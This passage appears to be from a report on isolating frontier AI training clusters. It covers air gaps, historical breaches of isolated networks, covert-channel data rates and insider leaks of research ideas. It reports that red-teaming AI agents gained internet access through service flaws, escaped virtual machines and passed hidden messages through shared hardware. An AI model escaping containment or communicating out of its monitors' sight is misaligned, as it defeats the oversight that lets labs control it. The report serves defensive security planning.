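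Both of OpenAI's environments had a physical route to the internet that only software blocked. After the July incident, the company removed some connections but kept others for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It then had teams of AI agents search for weaknesses, and they gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one of these services. The same flaws would not have given them internet access if the cluster had never been connected to outside networks.

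These incidents therefore support physical disconnection, and they do not show that an air gap can fail. They also suggest checking connections for logging and authentication first, because each one is a possible way out and they are easy to forget when they seem harmless.

On October 23, OpenAI announced that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its agents can learn to browse and search in what the company calls an "offline world", a large stored copy of web pages. They can communicate only with other authorised agents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI had paused frontier training after the September incident and resumed on October 1. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα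 μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

OpenAI says its red-teaming agents, which simulate attackers, found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while evading its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit or easier to detect may still exist, and the finding rests on the company's own tests. The agents also found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and a way to pass messages to each other through shared hardware. An air gap would not stop agents on the same machine from communicating this way, so a lab would need separate protection against it.

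OpenAI has not described its training clusters as air-gapped, and its policy restricts what the models can reach but does not necessarily restrict the buildings' connections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that a true air gap would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. He argues that research teams would have to move to the data centres, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. The SL5 design avoids this with encrypted links to remote offices, so it is not strictly air-gapped.

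According to InfoCom, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer also said that training environments are hard to keep closed because they need many different tools and resources, and thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing them.

A stored copy of the web could make a real air gap more practical. One reason to keep a training cluster online was to teach agents to browse, but a lab could instead import the copy like any other dataset. The copy would go out of date, and agents could not practise on live services, only on any the lab simulated.

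| System | Finished models or training? | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GPT-4 service, 2024 | Runs a finished model | No internet connection |
| Agreements with eight companies, 2026 | Deploy AI for operational use | Classified networks |
| Pentagon plan for classified data, 2026 | Would train existing models further | Accredited data centres |
| OpenAI's offline training, 2026 | Trains frontier models | No live internet access for models, but no announced air gap |
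| SL5 prototype, planned for 2026 | Tests the design | Planned air gap |

### How intruders have reached isolated networks

Attackers had been getting into networks without internet connections long before labs considered using them for AI. The table lists six well-documented cases.

| When | Target | Way in | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | US Central Command, including classified systems | Carried drive | Spying software spread, and the Pentagon banned removable drives for over a year |
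| 2009–2010 | Natanz uranium enrichment plant, Iran | Suppliers and carried drives | About 1,000 centrifuges destroyed, by an outside estimate |
| 2010 | SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret data | Insider | Chelsea Manning copied more than 700,000 documents |
| 2013 | US National Security Agency | Insider employed by a contractor | Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million documents, by a congressional committee's count |
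| 2016 | South Korea's military intranet | A supplier, and a connection left in place after maintenance | Attackers stole 235 GB, including war plans |
| 2022–2024 | A government organisation in Europe | Carried drives | Attackers collected confidential files |

The US deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, disclosed the first case in 2010 and called it the most significant breach of US military computers until then. The security company ESET reported the last one in 2024.

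Several of these networks resembled the proposed SL5 Network. SIPRNet, for example, connects bases around the world through encryption devices and has no open connection to the internet. As far as the public accounts show, the attackers did not need to break the encryption between sites in any of the six cases. They used people and objects that were inside for legitimate reasons.

At Natanz, a computer program called Stuxnet made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Investigators traced the early infections to five Iranian companies, some of which supplied industrial control equipment. Stuxnet did not have to send data out of the network to succeed, and neither would an attack meant to spoil a training run.

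The South Korean network was meant to be physically separate from the internet, but a lawmaker said in 2017 that a connection between the two had remained in place for more than a year. As with OpenAI's environments, people believed the network was disconnected and had not checked thoroughly enough. A lab therefore needs to inspect its cables regularly, especially after contractors have worked on them. The attackers took 235 GB, about an eighth of the size of the 2 TB model used as an example earlier, so stealing a smaller model is already realistic.

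Insiders are harder to guard against because they do not have to cross the boundary over a network. An outbound bandwidth cap could delay a network theft by months, but 2 TB fits on a drive smaller than a matchbox, and someone who could copy the weights onto a drive and carry it out would bypass the cap. The SL5 draft uses encrypted drives to transfer data between enclaves, so staff have a legitimate reason to handle such drives and the lab has to track each one.

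We can't calculate a failure rate from this record because it includes only attacks that were discovered and disclosed, and nobody knows how many isolated networks have never had an intruder. IAPS nevertheless warns that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. A lab should plan for an intruder getting in eventually, which is why the SL5 design puts enclaves inside its isolated network.

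### Signals from machines with no connection

Researchers have also built covert channels, which send data out of an isolated computer through a physical effect not meant for communication. Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel ran many of the experiments. Malware already on the computer has to send the data, so a covert channel doesn't help an attacker break in. The receiver generally has to be close by, often within a few metres.

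The table gives the highest rate the researchers published for each of five channels, and how long each would need to send a 256-bit encryption key or a 2 TB model.

| Channel | Published rate | 256-bit key | 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, to a neighbouring computer (2015) | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 228 million years |
| Fan noise (2016) | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes | 2 million years |
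| Radio signals in the Wi-Fi band (2020) | 100 bits a second | 2.6 seconds | 5,100 years |
| Power line (2018) | 1,000 bits a second | 0.26 seconds | 510 years |
| Hard-drive light (2017) | 4,000 bits a second | 0.06 seconds | 130 years |

None of these channels is a practical way to steal a large model, but all of them could send a 256-bit key within two days. A key can be worth almost as much as the weights, because a thief who had intercepted an encrypted drive in transit between two enclaves would need only the key to read the whole model.

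Research code falls between the two. The 2 MB training pipeline from the earlier example would take about 4.4 hours to transfer at 1,000 bits a second.

It is unclear how often real attackers use such channels. In 2021, ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware designed to attack air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives, and ESET found no case of attackers using sound or radio signals. Such signals would be difficult to detect, so their absence from public reports is only weak evidence that the most capable states don't use them. Most of the experiments used ordinary office computers. A hall full of accelerators might produce stronger signals, but also far more noise.

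The SL5 draft's rules on shielding and power equipment address two of these channels. Its rule on storing accelerators' keys in dedicated hardware protects the keys more directly, because malware on the host cannot transmit a key it cannot read.

### Ideas that fit in a person's memory

Research ideas can leave an isolated site without any device. An employee can remember a 100-word description, which is about 600 bytes, or less than a billionth of the size of the example model. RAND's report on algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, gives the example of the attention mechanism behind today's language models. It was one of the most important ideas in the field, yet someone could have revealed it in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

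Such ideas are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to train a model. The report cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power required to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Over a year, that is a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8.

A developer whose methods were a year out of date would need nearly three times as much computing power for the same result. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but a stolen training method can improve every model they build afterwards. Using the method requires chips, data and skilled engineers, though a thief without them could still sell it to a better-equipped buyer.

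Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for attackers to obtain such ideas and asked 20 experts how feasible they were. The experts thought recruiting insiders and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They also saw a major risk that employees would reveal something by accident, for example in a conference talk. These are the judgements of a small group, but they fit the history of classified networks, from which people have repeatedly taken information.

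Network isolation did not stop Jack Teixeira, a member of the US Air National Guard, from sharing classified information in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. According to an FBI affidavit, he first copied out text from documents at work, and later took documents home and photographed them because he feared that someone would notice him copying.

A Red Zone still limits how much an insider can steal this way. Without a phone, a camera or a removable drive, they can take only what they can remember or write on a hidden piece of paper. That is enough for a tuning trick but probably not for a pipeline of 50,000 lines. Isolation therefore protects the details of an implementation much better than the idea behind it, though a capable rival who has the idea may be able to work out the details.

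The main defence that RAND's researchers propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person knows only the parts they need. Suppose that each person who knows an idea has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, and that these chances are independent. With n people, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 39% for 500 people but 5% for 50. The rate is an assumption, but telling fewer people helps whatever the exact rate is.

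Keeping an idea within a small group also slows research. Engineers often have to know a training method to apply it, and researchers cannot build on results they haven't heard of. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more over ideas than over weights. A lab can put the weights on a few guarded machines, but ideas are in documents, messages and conversations throughout the organisation.

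Even if nobody leaks anything, outsiders can infer part of how a product works from its answers and response times. The first models that reasoned at length before answering made the general approach obvious to competitors. A lab that sells its models cannot hide such an idea by isolating the cluster that trained them. A subtle change to the training process may leave no outward trace, so the lab gains more from keeping it secret.

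Another lab may independently discover an idea within weeks, or a better method may replace it. Strict secrecy therefore makes more sense for ideas that could give their owner an advantage for years, although people may not be able to tell at the time which ideas those are.

RAND's researchers define five security levels for ideas, separate from those for weights. A lab might protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas only at level 2, which involves little more than good ordinary practice. Protecting ideas at level 4 or 5 would require shielded, compartmented buildings, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers can travel and whom they can talk to. Some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help.
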